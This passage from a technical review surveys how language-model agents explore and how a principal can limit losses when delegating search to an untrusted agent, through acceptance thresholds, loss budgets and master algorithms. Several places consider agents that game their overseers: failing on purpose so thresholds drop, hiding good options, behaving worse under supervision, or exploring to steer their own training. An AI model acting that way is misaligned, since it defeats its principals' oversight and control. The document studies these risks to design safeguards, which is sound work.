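| Memory, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

Yan and colleagues trained a separate controller, a learned rule outside the agent, for each of six settings. The controller beat the long allowance in five of them, but by only one task in programming and one in customer service. The savings are more convincing, since in programming the agent used about half as many tokens as with the long allowance.

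*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested an even simpler rule, in which agents start at the lowest reasoning effort and move up only after a check shows that they have failed. The rule did at least as well as always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark tested, and it was cheaper for most of the commercial models. On tasks easy enough to solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

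In all three studies, budgets that responded to the situation did better, but none of the studies compared an agent's unaided judgement with a good adaptive rule.

### Giving the agent the odds

A model may explore badly because it lacks the relevant probabilities or because it can't work out what they imply. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The agent can name a box at any time, which ends the game. It can also look inside boxes first, but each look multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. The best strategy is to look in the most likely box first and to name a box once its probability is above γ.

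Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the agent should name the first box immediately, for an expected reward of 0.6. If γ is 0.9, it should look in the first box and, if that is empty, look in the second, for an expected reward of 0.86.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it didn't know the probabilities and in 94% when it did. The 23% is unsurprising, since nobody could find the best strategy without the probabilities. But even when the model knew them, it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games if it had to answer without reasoning first. The model could work out the best strategy, but only when it had the probabilities and could reason before answering.

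Realistic tasks require estimating the odds. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then corrected the stated confidence using the model's past accuracy. If looking something up leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and multiplies the reward by 0.9, the model should look it up whenever its chance of being right unaided is below 72%. They also tested a programming task in which file names gave clues to the files' formats. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to use those clues reliably, but supplying the estimated probabilities improved its decisions.

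With this method, the principal supplies the probabilities and prices, and the agent works out what to do. A few lines of code could do the same in the box game. The agent's judgement is more useful where nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

### Training an agent to explore

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make exploration worse. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps with no task to complete, then measured how much of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions each model had discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the list before training that rewarded only completed tasks, and 18.8% afterward. The larger Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 22.2% to 12.6%, and after training it usually stopped exploring within a dozen steps. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, found 89.5%.

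Poor exploration can be worse than none. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, which then attempted tasks in the explored world. Notes from Opus raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from an untrained Qwen3-4B lowered it by 2.2 points.

They then added one exploration run, rewarded for coverage, for every five ordinary training runs. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before getting its task. When the researchers moved objects, changed what actions required and added distractions in one of the worlds, the agent with exploration training lost less performance than the one trained only on tasks. But the researchers wrote the list that defined good coverage, so the method depends on their judgement of what is worth finding.

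Jiang and colleagues, whose agents get up to three attempts at a puzzle, train exploration without any such list, by giving earlier attempts credit for later success. Their results show what the agent gives up in exchange:

| Task and training | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, across attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
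| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, across attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

After three attempts, the gain is 19 points on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop (the paper's abstract swaps these figures). But on the first attempt, the agent with the new training does worse on both tasks, so the ordinary agent is the better choice for a user who gets only one try.

### What a learned rule is optimal for

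Training pushes a learned rule towards the highest average reward over the training tasks. At best, the resulting policy is right for someone who expects the same mix of tasks as in training and whose goal matches the training objective.

Which agent does better on MineSweeper depends on how much each further attempt reduces the value of a success. Jiang and colleagues trained their agent with a discount of 0.6 per attempt, and at that discount it beats the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent is better if each further attempt reduces the value of a success to less than about 36% of what it was. The training discount that gave the highest success rate within three attempts was 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, but about 0.9 on MineSweeper.

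For the first condition, suppose an agent was trained only on bandits with one arm that always gave a reward and one that never did. The best rule for those bandits is to try one arm and switch for good if it fails. On the company's sign-up pages, both arms would probably fail on their first visitor. The agent never saw both arms fail in training, so the training reward doesn't determine what it does next.

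The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging, but those tasks differed only slightly from the training tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task and tested them on two others. Their agent solved 81% of one new kind and 50% of the other, compared with 58% and 36% for an agent trained in the ordinary way. On each familiar kind, their agent solved at least 89% of tasks. On puzzles with more boxes or more mines than in training, both kinds of agent did worse, but theirs still scored 5 to 10 points higher at the hardest level.

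Karim and Keon trained a small neural network from scratch on artificial versions of their laboratory problem. On new artificial problems, it matched the simple rule and made better final choices than all five language models. It worked on both real proteins, which it had never seen, but less well than the best scripted rule. It wasn't optimal even on problems like those in its training. It almost never re-tested a candidate, although the simple rule does best on those problems with one re-test per round.

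### Mistakes or different goals

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a goal and scored it on that goal, so a low score could mean that the model explored incompetently or that it was pursuing a different goal. Most of the evidence points to incompetence. A model that valued re-testing for its own sake would have kept re-testing when Karim and Keon gave it a list of new candidates. Maps and stated probabilities also improved exploration without any change to the goal.

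More capable models tend to explore better, as *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) found in an earlier generation of models. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple strategies beat language models on all of its tasks, but its detailed example is Qwen2.5-7B, which spent most of its budget around the first peak it found when searching for the highest point of a landscape. Results from a model that small are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

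The narrowing that Ye and colleagues found after task training is harder to classify. Their agents kept using habits that had earned reward in training, even when told to explore. This doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own, but a principal who wanted exploration would get just as little of it either way.

The distinction matters because better information or a stronger model can correct a mistake, but an agent with a different goal may use both to pursue that goal more effectively. These tests are unlikely to detect such an agent because their tasks are games and simulations in which the model has little to gain from exploring too much or too little. A model that explores strategically to steer its later training, like those of Jang and colleagues, could do well on every test described here.

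## Guarantees when the agent searches and proposes

A principal often can't tell what an agent wants, and sometimes can't watch it explore either. Guo's deadline doesn't help then, because the principal has to see how long the agent works and what it finds. But a principal that can check and refuse the agent's final proposal can limit its losses from delegating, almost regardless of the agent's goals.

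### A minimum quality for proposals

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study an agent that examines n candidates and proposes one. Suppose the company asks an agent for a new sign-up page. The agent drafts ten designs, evaluates them privately and submits one. Each design has some quality for the company and some value to the agent, and the agent may prefer a design that is worse for the company. The company knows how quality varies among designs in general and can measure the quality of the one it receives, but never sees the other nine.

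The company announces in advance which proposals it will accept. If the agent submits anything else, or nothing, both sides get zero. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the company can set a minimum quality that guarantees it, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining the same ten designs itself and picking the best. This holds however much their preferences conflict, as long as the agent would rather have any acceptable design adopted than none.

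The guarantee covers only the proposal. If the agent tries out its drafts on real visitors, the company also loses sign-ups during the search and needs a separate limit on those losses.

### Why the company gets at least half

The proof comes from a gambling problem. A gambler sees offers one at a time and has to take or leave each one before seeing the next. A "prophet" sees all the offers in advance and takes the best. Bounds on how far the gambler falls behind the prophet are called prophet inequalities. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first offer above a suitable threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as the prophet, whatever order the offers come in.

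If the ten designs are lined up in order of the agent's preference, with its favourite first, the agent proposes the first one that meets the company's threshold, and the gambler would take the same one.

Let t be the threshold and P the probability that at least one design meets it. Let E be the total expected excess, the average amount by which each design exceeds t (counting shortfalls as zero), summed over all ten. The best design is never worth more than t plus the total excess, so the company gets at most t + E on average by searching alone.

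With delegation, the company gets at least t whenever some design passes, which contributes Pt. It also gets part of the excess. If only one design passes, the agent has to propose it, and the company gets all of that design's excess. For any given design, the chance that none of the others passes is at least 1 − P, and this chance doesn't depend on the design's own quality. Therefore

$$\text{delegating} \;\ge\; P\,t + (1-P)\,E, \qquad \text{searching alone} \;\le\; t + E$$

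Kleinberg and Kleinberg choose t so that P is 1/2, which makes the first bound half of the second. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) chooses t so that E equals t, so delegating gives at least t and searching alone gives at most 2t. Neither calculation uses the agent's preferences.

No rule can guarantee the company more than half of what it would get on average by searching alone. Suppose designs are normally worth 1 to the company, but there is a 1% chance that one of the ten is worth 100, and the agent likes that one least. Searching alone gives the company 1.99 on average. If the threshold lets ordinary designs through, the agent always proposes one of those and the company gets 1. If the threshold excludes them, the company has a 1% chance of getting 100, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a similar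 example to show that more complicated acceptance rules can't guarantee more than half either.

The guarantees are better when quality varies continuously and is unrelated to the agent's preferences. The company can then guarantee itself at least 63% of what it would get alone. If it can also see how much the agent values the proposal, the figure rises to nearly 75% when there are many candidates. To achieve this, the company demands higher quality from proposals that the agent likes more.

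### What the company needs to know

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the agent's preferences. An accepted design then has an average quality halfway between t and 1, so the company expects

$$(1-t^n)\,\frac{1+t}{2}$$

The table gives this figure for an agent that examines ten designs, one that secretly stops after three, and one that examines ten and prefers the worst acceptable design. If the company searched on its own, it would get 0.91 with ten designs and 0.75 with three.

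| Threshold | Ten designs, independent preferences | Ten designs, opposed preferences | Three designs, independent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.933 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

With ten designs and independent preferences, a threshold of 0.72 is close to the best possible and gives the company 91% of what it would get alone. This threshold also works well against an agent with opposed preferences.

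In this example, the threshold from Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof is 0.933. It gives the company at least half of 0.91, as guaranteed, but half of all searches end without an acceptable design, and with independent preferences the company would do slightly better with no threshold. The threshold of Abdi and colleagues, 0.64, has the same worst-case guarantee and does much better here.

The company needs to know how many designs the agent examines. If the agent stops after three, the threshold of 0.72 gives only 0.54, barely more than no threshold. The best threshold for three designs is 0.46, which gives 0.66. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that the company should care more about how hard the agent searched than how much it likes its own proposal.

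The company can learn something about the agent's effort from failed searches. With a threshold of 0.72, an agent that examines ten designs finds nothing acceptable 4% of the time, while one that examines three fails 37% of the time. But if the company lowers its threshold after many failures, the agent has a reason to fail on purpose.

### Learning the threshold from experience

The company also has to know how quality varies among designs. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) note in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* that without this knowledge, a company can get from a single agent an arbitrarily small fraction of what it would get alone. They study a company that starts without this knowledge and learns by changing its acceptance rule from one round to the next.

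If the agent thinks only about the current round, the company can learn quickly. The company's regret relative to the best fixed rule grows no faster than √(T log T) over T rounds, under some technical conditions. If the agent has the same options with the same values in every round, regret grows no faster than log log T.

A patient agent is much harder to deal with because it can hide a design that the company would like, so that the company keeps accepting one the agent prefers. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the agent values future rounds as much as the present one, no learning method can prevent regret from growing in proportion to T. If the agent discounts the future, the company can delay its response to what it sees. Any benefit from hiding a good design then comes too late to make up for what the agent loses now.

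### Proposals with several parts

An agent may also propose a set, such as two of three projects to run. Abdi and colleagues give an example with two safe projects, each worth 1 to the principal, and a risky one worth 12 with a probability of 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent knows how the risky project would turn out, but it values each safe project at 2 and the risky one at only 1. If the principal accepts any two projects, the agent proposes both safe ones, and the principal gets 2. If the principal accepts at most one safe project, the agent proposes one and adds the risky project whenever it would succeed, and the principal gets 4 on average. With full information, the principal would get 4.75 on average.

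The rule reserves a place for a risky project that the agent undervalues. Abdi and colleagues prove that rules of this type guarantee half of the full-information value whenever the limits on what the agent may combine form a *matroid*. Matroids include limits such as "at most k items" and "at most one item from each group". The previous best guarantee was a quarter.

Other limits are harder, such as a fixed total budget for projects of different sizes. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, cover every case in which any part of an acceptable combination is also acceptable. They prove that the principal can be guaranteed just over 41% and that no rule can guarantee more than about 48%. A gambler who must decide on each item as it arrives isn't guaranteed any fixed fraction in these cases. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, the exact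 correspondence between delegation and the gambler's problem holds only for matroids.

### When the agent pays to search

So far, the number of candidates has been fixed. If the agent uses its own resources on each one and decides when to stop searching, the threshold also affects how much it explores.

Suppose each draft lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and the agent can make as many as it likes. The agent's own value for a design is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of quality. A new draft passes with probability 1 − t and is then worth 0.5 to the agent on average, so drafting is worthwhile only if (1 − t)/2 is more than 0.1, which means t is below 0.8. If the threshold is just below 0.8, the agent drafts until a design passes, which takes about five attempts, and the company gets 0.9. Just above 0.8, the agent never starts and the company gets nothing. To set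 the threshold safely, the company now has to know how much drafting lowers the agent's payoff and how the agent values designs.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg find a guarantee for one kind of costly search, in which the principal also counts the costs as a loss. Both sides know what each option would be worth to them, but not whether it is feasible. Checking option i costs c_i, and the option is feasible with probability p_i. As with Scully and Terenin's two boxes, a principal searching alone should start with the highest Gittins index. For an option worth x_i to the principal, the index is

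$$x_i - \frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The agent calculates the index from its own values, so it checks the options in a different order than the principal would. But if the principal accepts only options whose index, calculated from the principal's values, is above a suitable threshold, the principal still gets at least half of what it would get after costs by searching alone.

This works because a feasible option has a known value, so the principal can decide which options to allow before the agent checks any of them. The threshold doesn't reduce what the agent gains from checking an allowed option.

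Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) prove in *Delegated Pandora's Box* that no such guarantee holds once an option can have several possible values. One version of their example has 100 options, and inspecting any of them costs each side 0.995. Each option is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1%, and otherwise nothing. Independently, it is worth 20,000 to the agent with probability 1 in 20,000, and otherwise nothing. On average, each inspection therefore gives each side a net gain of 0.005, and a principal searching alone would earn about 0.32.

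If the principal refuses options that are worthless to it, the agent's expected gain from an inspection falls from 1 to 0.01, so the agent inspects nothing. If the principal accepts worthless options, the agent inspects them, but it keeps looking for its own prize after it has found one for the principal. The principal's best policy is to allow the agent a single option, which earns the principal about 0.005, less than 2% of what it would get on its own. In such examples, this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of options.

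Bechtel and colleagues also consider a principal that pays all the inspection costs. This doesn't restore a constant guarantee, because the agent then inspects too much. But for some constraints, the principal can restore one by splitting the cost of each inspection with the agent. The agent pays what it expects to gain from outcomes the principal would accept, up to the full cost. The agent is then willing to inspect an option even though the principal will refuse bad results.

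With cost sharing, the principal can guarantee itself at least 12.5% of what it would get alone when the constraint is a matroid, such as when it chooses a single option. The fraction is about 9% for matching problems, such as assigning workers to jobs, and 4% when the chosen options have to fit within a total size. The method requires knowing how the agent's values vary. Bechtel and colleagues show that without this information, the principal can't guarantee itself any constant fraction.

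A principal can sometimes delegate costly search without losing any value. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Postl found a condition in 2004 under which this is true for a choice between two boxes that cost the same to open.

The results of Kleinberg and Kleinberg and of Bechtel and colleagues assume that the principal can verify a proposal. For a web page, verifying a proposal requires testing it on visitors, which is itself exploration that the company pays for. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) studies the case where the principal pays for inspection and the agent may misreport an option's value.

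### When options expire

An agent looking for job candidates or investments may have to propose an option before it sees the next one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) shows that this constraint makes delegation much less reliable.

In their simplest example, there are two rounds:

| | Probability | Value to agent | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, option A | 75% | 3 | 1 |
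| Round 1, option B | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| Round 2, option C | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| Round 2, option D | 25% | 16 | 4 |

If the principal searches alone, it takes B if B appears in round 1 and otherwise waits for round 2, for an average payoff of 5. If it delegates and accepts anything in round 2, the agent expects 5.5 from waiting, so it passes up B and the principal gets 4. The principal does best to accept only B and C. Waiting is then worth only 1.5 to the agent, so it proposes B when it can, and the principal gets 4.25. The principal has to refuse D, even though D is as good for it as C, because the agent values D so highly that it would pass up B for a chance at D.

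If the principal accepts proposals only in the round with the highest average value, it always secures at least 1/n of what it would get alone, where n is the number of rounds. Braun and colleagues prove that, in general, the principal can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their worst case, the agent's possible rewards differ so widely that the agent keeps waiting for a bigger one while options that are good for the principal expire. Letting the agent look k rounds ahead or make k proposals raises the fraction only to about k/n.

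The principal does better when the agent has less to gain from waiting. If the agent's best outcome is worth at most α times its worst, the principal can secure a fraction of the order of log log α/log α, however many rounds there are. If the principal never sees the agent's preferences and doesn't know how they vary, the fraction falls to the order of 1/α. The agent's preferences therefore matter much more when options expire than when the agent can compare all its candidates before proposing one.

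### Paying the agent to explore

In some settings the principal sees every choice the agent makes but can't give it orders. An online shop, for example, can offer customers discounts on products it wants them to try. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies a bandit in which the agent picks the arms and the principal offers a payment for each one. Each arm gives separate rewards to the agent and the principal, and the principal sees only its own.

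The agent picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and payment. Suppose the agent's averages are 0.6 for arm A and 0.4 for arm B, while the principal earns 0.3 from A and 0.8 from B. If the principal offers just over 0.2 for B, the agent chooses B, and the principal keeps almost 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it would earn from A. The principal has to find this amount by trial and error, and it changes as the agent learns.

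If the agent never explores on its own, the regret of Liu and Ratliff's method over T rounds grows like √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. If the agent sometimes explores, it grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

Payments are harder to set when the agent explores, because if it ignores an offer, the principal can't tell whether the payment was too small or the agent was exploring. Liu and Ratliff therefore repeat each search for the right payment several times and add a larger margin to the result. They leave open whether another method could do better. If the agent already knows its own average rewards and departs from its best option only to explore, regret grows like √T again. An earlier method's regret in that case grew like T^(11/12), which is about 316,000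 for a million rounds.

These guarantees require the agent's own exploration to fade on a schedule. In round t, the probability that the agent explores must be at most

$$c_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(2t)}{t}}$$

and the principal has to know this limit. With c₀ = 1, the agent may explore in about 3% of rounds around round 10,000 and 0.4% around round 1,000,000, or about 7,000 rounds in total. The agent can choose any arm when it explores, but it has no say over how much exploration the limit allows. If it kept exploring in 1% of rounds, the principal could lose reward in 10,000 of the million rounds, and its regret could grow in proportion to the horizon.

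Liu and Ratliff also assume that the agent responds only to the current payment. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) points out that an agent dealing repeatedly with the same principal could use its choices to influence the principal's future behavior, for example by turning down a sufficient payment now to get a larger one later.

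## Limits the principal can enforce

A minimum quality for proposals controls what the principal ends up with, but it doesn't limit what the agent loses while searching. To limit those losses, the principal can set a rule that each trial the agent suggests must satisfy before it goes ahead.

### A running loss budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind what the current content would have earned. The current content is the baseline. If μ₀ is its average reward and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose, the limit is

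$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every round } t$$

The running budget is the left side minus the right side. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it, and each trial of an arm with average reward μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀.

Suppose the baseline reward is 0.5 and α is 0.1. A baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and a trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so it takes nine baseline rounds to make up for one such trial. An arm that averages 0.4 uses 0.05 per trial on average. Any arm that averages above 0.45 adds to the budget, even if it is worse than the baseline.

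The simplest way to respect the limit is to save the whole budget before exploring, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. It plays the baseline until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the whole horizon, then lets that algorithm run freely. With K new arms and T rounds, that loss is of order √(KT), so saving takes about √(KT)/(αμ₀) rounds. In the example, αμ₀ is 0.05, so saving takes about 20√(KT) rounds.

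Their better method, Conservative UCB, saves and explores in turns. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for every arm's average reward.
2. It picks the arm whose interval reaches highest, as UCB does.
3. It estimates the budget pessimistically, valuing all past trials and the proposed one at the bottom of the arm's interval, but never below zero.
4. It plays the proposed arm if this estimate is at least zero, and otherwise plays the baseline.

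Suppose one new arm has an average reward of 0.6, the noise has variance 1, and the company accepts a 1% chance that the intervals are wrong. If the observed average always matched the true one, the bottom of the interval would stay at zero for about the first 100 trials, so each of those trials would need nine baseline rounds. As the interval narrows, the rule assigns a higher value to all the earlier trials. The total it has to save peaks at about 79 units of reward, which takes about 1,600 baseline rounds and loses about 160 units compared with playing the new arm. These figures are the same whether the horizon is 10,000 rounds or a million. Ignoring constants, BudgetFirst would need roughly 54,000 baseline rounds for a million-round horizon.

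In general, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KTL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where L grows like log T. The first term is what UCB could lose without any limit, so the limit only adds to regret, whereas under BudgetFirst it multiplies regret. Wu and colleagues also prove that, over long enough horizons, every algorithm that respects the limit has a worst-case regret of at least

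$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\;\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\}$$

Conservative UCB is therefore close to the best possible, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds even if the company checks only the final total. A very strict limit still makes learning practically impossible. With α at 0.0001, the company can give up only 0.5 units over 10,000 rounds, which is enough for one worthless trial.

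In practice, Conservative UCB is often too cautious. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation in which the rule was given its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of unrestricted UCB, so most of the extra regret came from the pessimistic estimates rather than the limit. The paper's own rule uses the rewards the agent has received, minus a margin for luck. When UCB's choice is too risky, the rule selects the most promising safe arm, and it falls back on the baseline only if there is none. Its regret bound is no better than Conservative UCB's, but its regret was lower in the paper's experiments. Enforcing the limit only at scheduled checkpoints reduced regret further.

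### When an untrusted agent proposes the trials

Conservative UCB chooses its own trials. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, separate the limit from the exploration, so that the same outer rule can supervise any bandit algorithm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline always pays a known amount μ₀. A trial may go ahead in round t only if

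$$\sum_{s<t} r_s \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

where r_s is the reward received in round s. The rule thus assumes that the next trial will pay nothing.

If we replace the bandit algorithm with an agent the principal doesn't trust, the loss limit still holds in every round, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing its trials. If the check passes, the total already meets the requirement for this round, and no trial can reduce the total. If the check fails, the rule plays the baseline, which adds μ₀ to the total while the requirement rises by only (1 − α)μ₀, so the limit still holds.

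The regret bound does not survive. Du and colleagues prove that regret is at most B(T) plus a constant, where B(T) is the regret bound of the algorithm inside. To see why they need B, consider the last round in which the rule played the baseline, after N earlier baseline rounds and m trials. The check failed, so

$$\alpha\mu_0 N \;<\; (1-\alpha)\mu_0(m+1)-(\text{reward from the } m \text{ trials})$$

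If the best arm averages μ\*, an algorithm with regret of at most B(m) earns at least μ\*m − B(m) from its trials, on average. Apart from noise, the right side is then at most

$$B(m)-\big(\mu^*-(1-\alpha)\mu_0\big)\,m+(1-\alpha)\mu_0$$

B(m) grows more slowly than m, so this eventually becomes negative. The number of baseline rounds N therefore has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the horizon. An untrusted agent offers no such B, so the argument fails for it.

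With a baseline of 0.5, a best arm of 0.6 and α at 0.1, an agent that proposes only worthless trials can run them in one round in ten. The company then earns an average of 0.45 per round, and its regret over 10,000 rounds is 1,500. If the agent always proposes the baseline instead, it uses none of its allowance and the regret is 1,000. Both agents stay within the limit throughout, and in both cases regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

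The same distinction applies to Wu and colleagues' analysis. Their confidence intervals cover every arm after any number of trials, so the limit holds with the stated probability regardless of who picks the arms. But their bound on how often a bad arm gets played depends on UCB picking the arms.

As with Guo's deadline, the limit holds only if the principal measures the results itself. The baseline figure must also come from data the agent can't influence. Du and colleagues' version holds with certainty only if the baseline has a known minimum reward above zero. A single visitor to a web page may not sign up and so yield no reward, so the company would have to settle for a limit that holds with high probability.

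A cumulative limit also lets an agent save up unused budget. After 100,000 rounds with an arm that averages 0.6, the budget is 15,000, enough for 33,000 worthless trials in a row. The company can prevent this by capping the budget. A cap of 45 would limit the agent to 100 worthless trials in a row.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies a stricter limit, under which the expected reward in every round must be at least 1 − α of the baseline's. In a medical trial, this protects each patient, not just the average. The paper's algorithm starts with small random variations on the baseline and uses the results to work out which larger changes are safe. This works for options that vary continuously, such as doses, if rewards depend linearly on their features. Two unrelated web pages have no intermediate versions between them, so under this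 limit the company could never try a page it knew nothing about.

### Running several exploration rules at once

A loss limit can't make an agent explore well, but the principal can run an alternative alongside the agent. A *master algorithm* runs several exploration rules, chooses which one acts in each round, and gives more rounds to those that do well. The agent could be one of these rules and UCB another.

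The master can't simply treat the rules as arms of a bandit, because a rule that explores a lot performs badly at first. If the master drops it then, the rule never collects the data it needs to improve. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) presents a master called Corral, designed to avoid this problem. Corral picks a rule at random each round and uses inverse propensity scoring, described earlier, so that the loss estimates each rule receives are correct on average. It also keeps each rule's probability from falling too close to zero, and responds more strongly to a rule's results when that rule's probability becomes low.

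With M rules, Corral's regret is of order √(MT) + M·R(T), where R(T) is the regret the best rule would have had on its own. To get this bound, the designer has to tune Corral using R(T), which is usually unknown. The best rule must also be *stable*, meaning that its regret grows no faster than the scale of the losses it sees. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary. They construct a pair of rules for which every master has linear regret, even though one of the rules would have constant regret on its own. These rules behave completely differently under a master than they do alone. An agent that explores well alone and badly under supervision would be a rule of this kind.

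Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues use a more transparent method in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020). Each rule has a claimed limit on its regret after it has been used for n rounds. The master divides the rounds among the rules so that these limits stay equal, and drops any rule found to exceed its limit.

For example, suppose one rule's regret over n rounds is at most √n and another's is at most 4√n. Out of 17,000 rounds, the master gives the first rule 16,000 and the second 1,000, so each rule's bound is about 126. The combined regret is at most about 253, compared with at most 130 if the first rule had played every round. In general, if the bounds hold for all M rules, the master's regret is at most about M times the lowest bound.

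The master can detect a broken promise without knowing the best arm. Suppose a rule has averaged 0.50 over 10,000 rounds and promised to lose at most 0.02 per round. If the promise holds, the best arm averages no more than 0.52. If another rule is averaging 0.55, and luck can't explain the difference, the first rule has broken its promise. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that if at least one rule keeps its promise, the master's regret stays within a multiplicative factor of the best promise that holds. That factor can be larger than M because the master loses some reward to a bad rule before dropping it.

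If that rule is UCB, the others can include an untrusted agent. The agent's promise then works as an exploration budget measured in lost reward. A tight promise gets the agent more rounds, but the master drops it sooner if it performs badly. The principal could also put the whole master inside Du and colleagues' outer rule. The master has the regret bound their proof needs, so the principal would have both the loss limit and a regret bound without trusting the agent. This assumes that the agent can't change the problem the other rules face, for example by permanently driving visitors away.

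### Harms the reward doesn't record

A loss limit protects only what the outer rule measures. In the earlier example, the company counts sign-ups but wants customers who stay. Page A, the baseline, turns 10% of visitors into sign-ups and 8% into lasting customers, while page B turns 12% into sign-ups and 6% into lasting customers. With α at 0.1, each visitor who sees page B adds 0.03 to a budget counted in sign-ups, more than the 0.01 that page A adds. The rule therefore never blocks page B, and the company loses a quarter of the lasting customers it would have had with page A.

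A second budget, counted in lasting customers, would limit page B to 40% of visitors. But the company may not know for months who has stayed. Until then, it has to count each visitor to page B as a total loss, which limits the page to 10% of visitors. Moradipari and colleagues cover a similar case, in which the safety limit applies to a different quantity from the reward. Their algorithm needs that quantity measured after every round. In both cases, someone has to anticipate the harm and find a way to measure it.

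The outer rule also assumes that a trial's worst outcome is zero reward. If a trial could lead to a fine worth 50 units of reward, the budget would have to reach 50.45 before the trial could go ahead, which would take 1,009 baseline rounds. The principal has to know the size of the worst possible loss to set this reserve.

### Delayed effects

In a bandit, a trial affects only the round in which it happens, but in reinforcement learning generally, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. For example, a shop that orders no stock this month saves money now but starts next month with empty shelves.

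*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) explains how this undermines a running budget. An action can look safe when the agent takes it and still lead to a situation from which the agent can't meet the limit. Returning to the baseline may not help immediately. Starting with empty shelves, the shop's usual ordering policy earns less than it would have if the shop had followed it all along, so a month on the baseline may add nothing to the budget.

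Their algorithm, CUCRL2, therefore checks whole policies instead of single actions. Before switching to a new policy, it pessimistically estimates what its past policies have earned and what the new one will earn, including losses while the system settles down. It follows the new policy only if the limit would still hold at the end of the planned period, and otherwise follows the baseline. In simulations of a shop's stock control over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the limit, while the same learning algorithm without the check often broke it early on.

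Regret still grows like √T, as it would without the limit. But the number of baseline steps may also grow like √T, whereas in a bandit it grows at most logarithmically. If the task restarts from the same situation at regular intervals, the number of baseline steps again grows logarithmically.

The guarantee for tasks without restarts assumes that every policy eventually reaches every situation from every other situation. The shop can always restock, so no mistake there is permanent. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether this assumption is necessary, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover the most serious mistakes, those that can't be undone.

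Supervising an untrusted agent is also harder here. In a bandit, the principal can apply the outer rule by assuming that the next trial earns nothing, without knowing anything else about it. Here the principal has to predict where the agent's policy will lead, which it can't do without a model of the environment and the ability to inspect the policy.

### Asking before an irreversible trial

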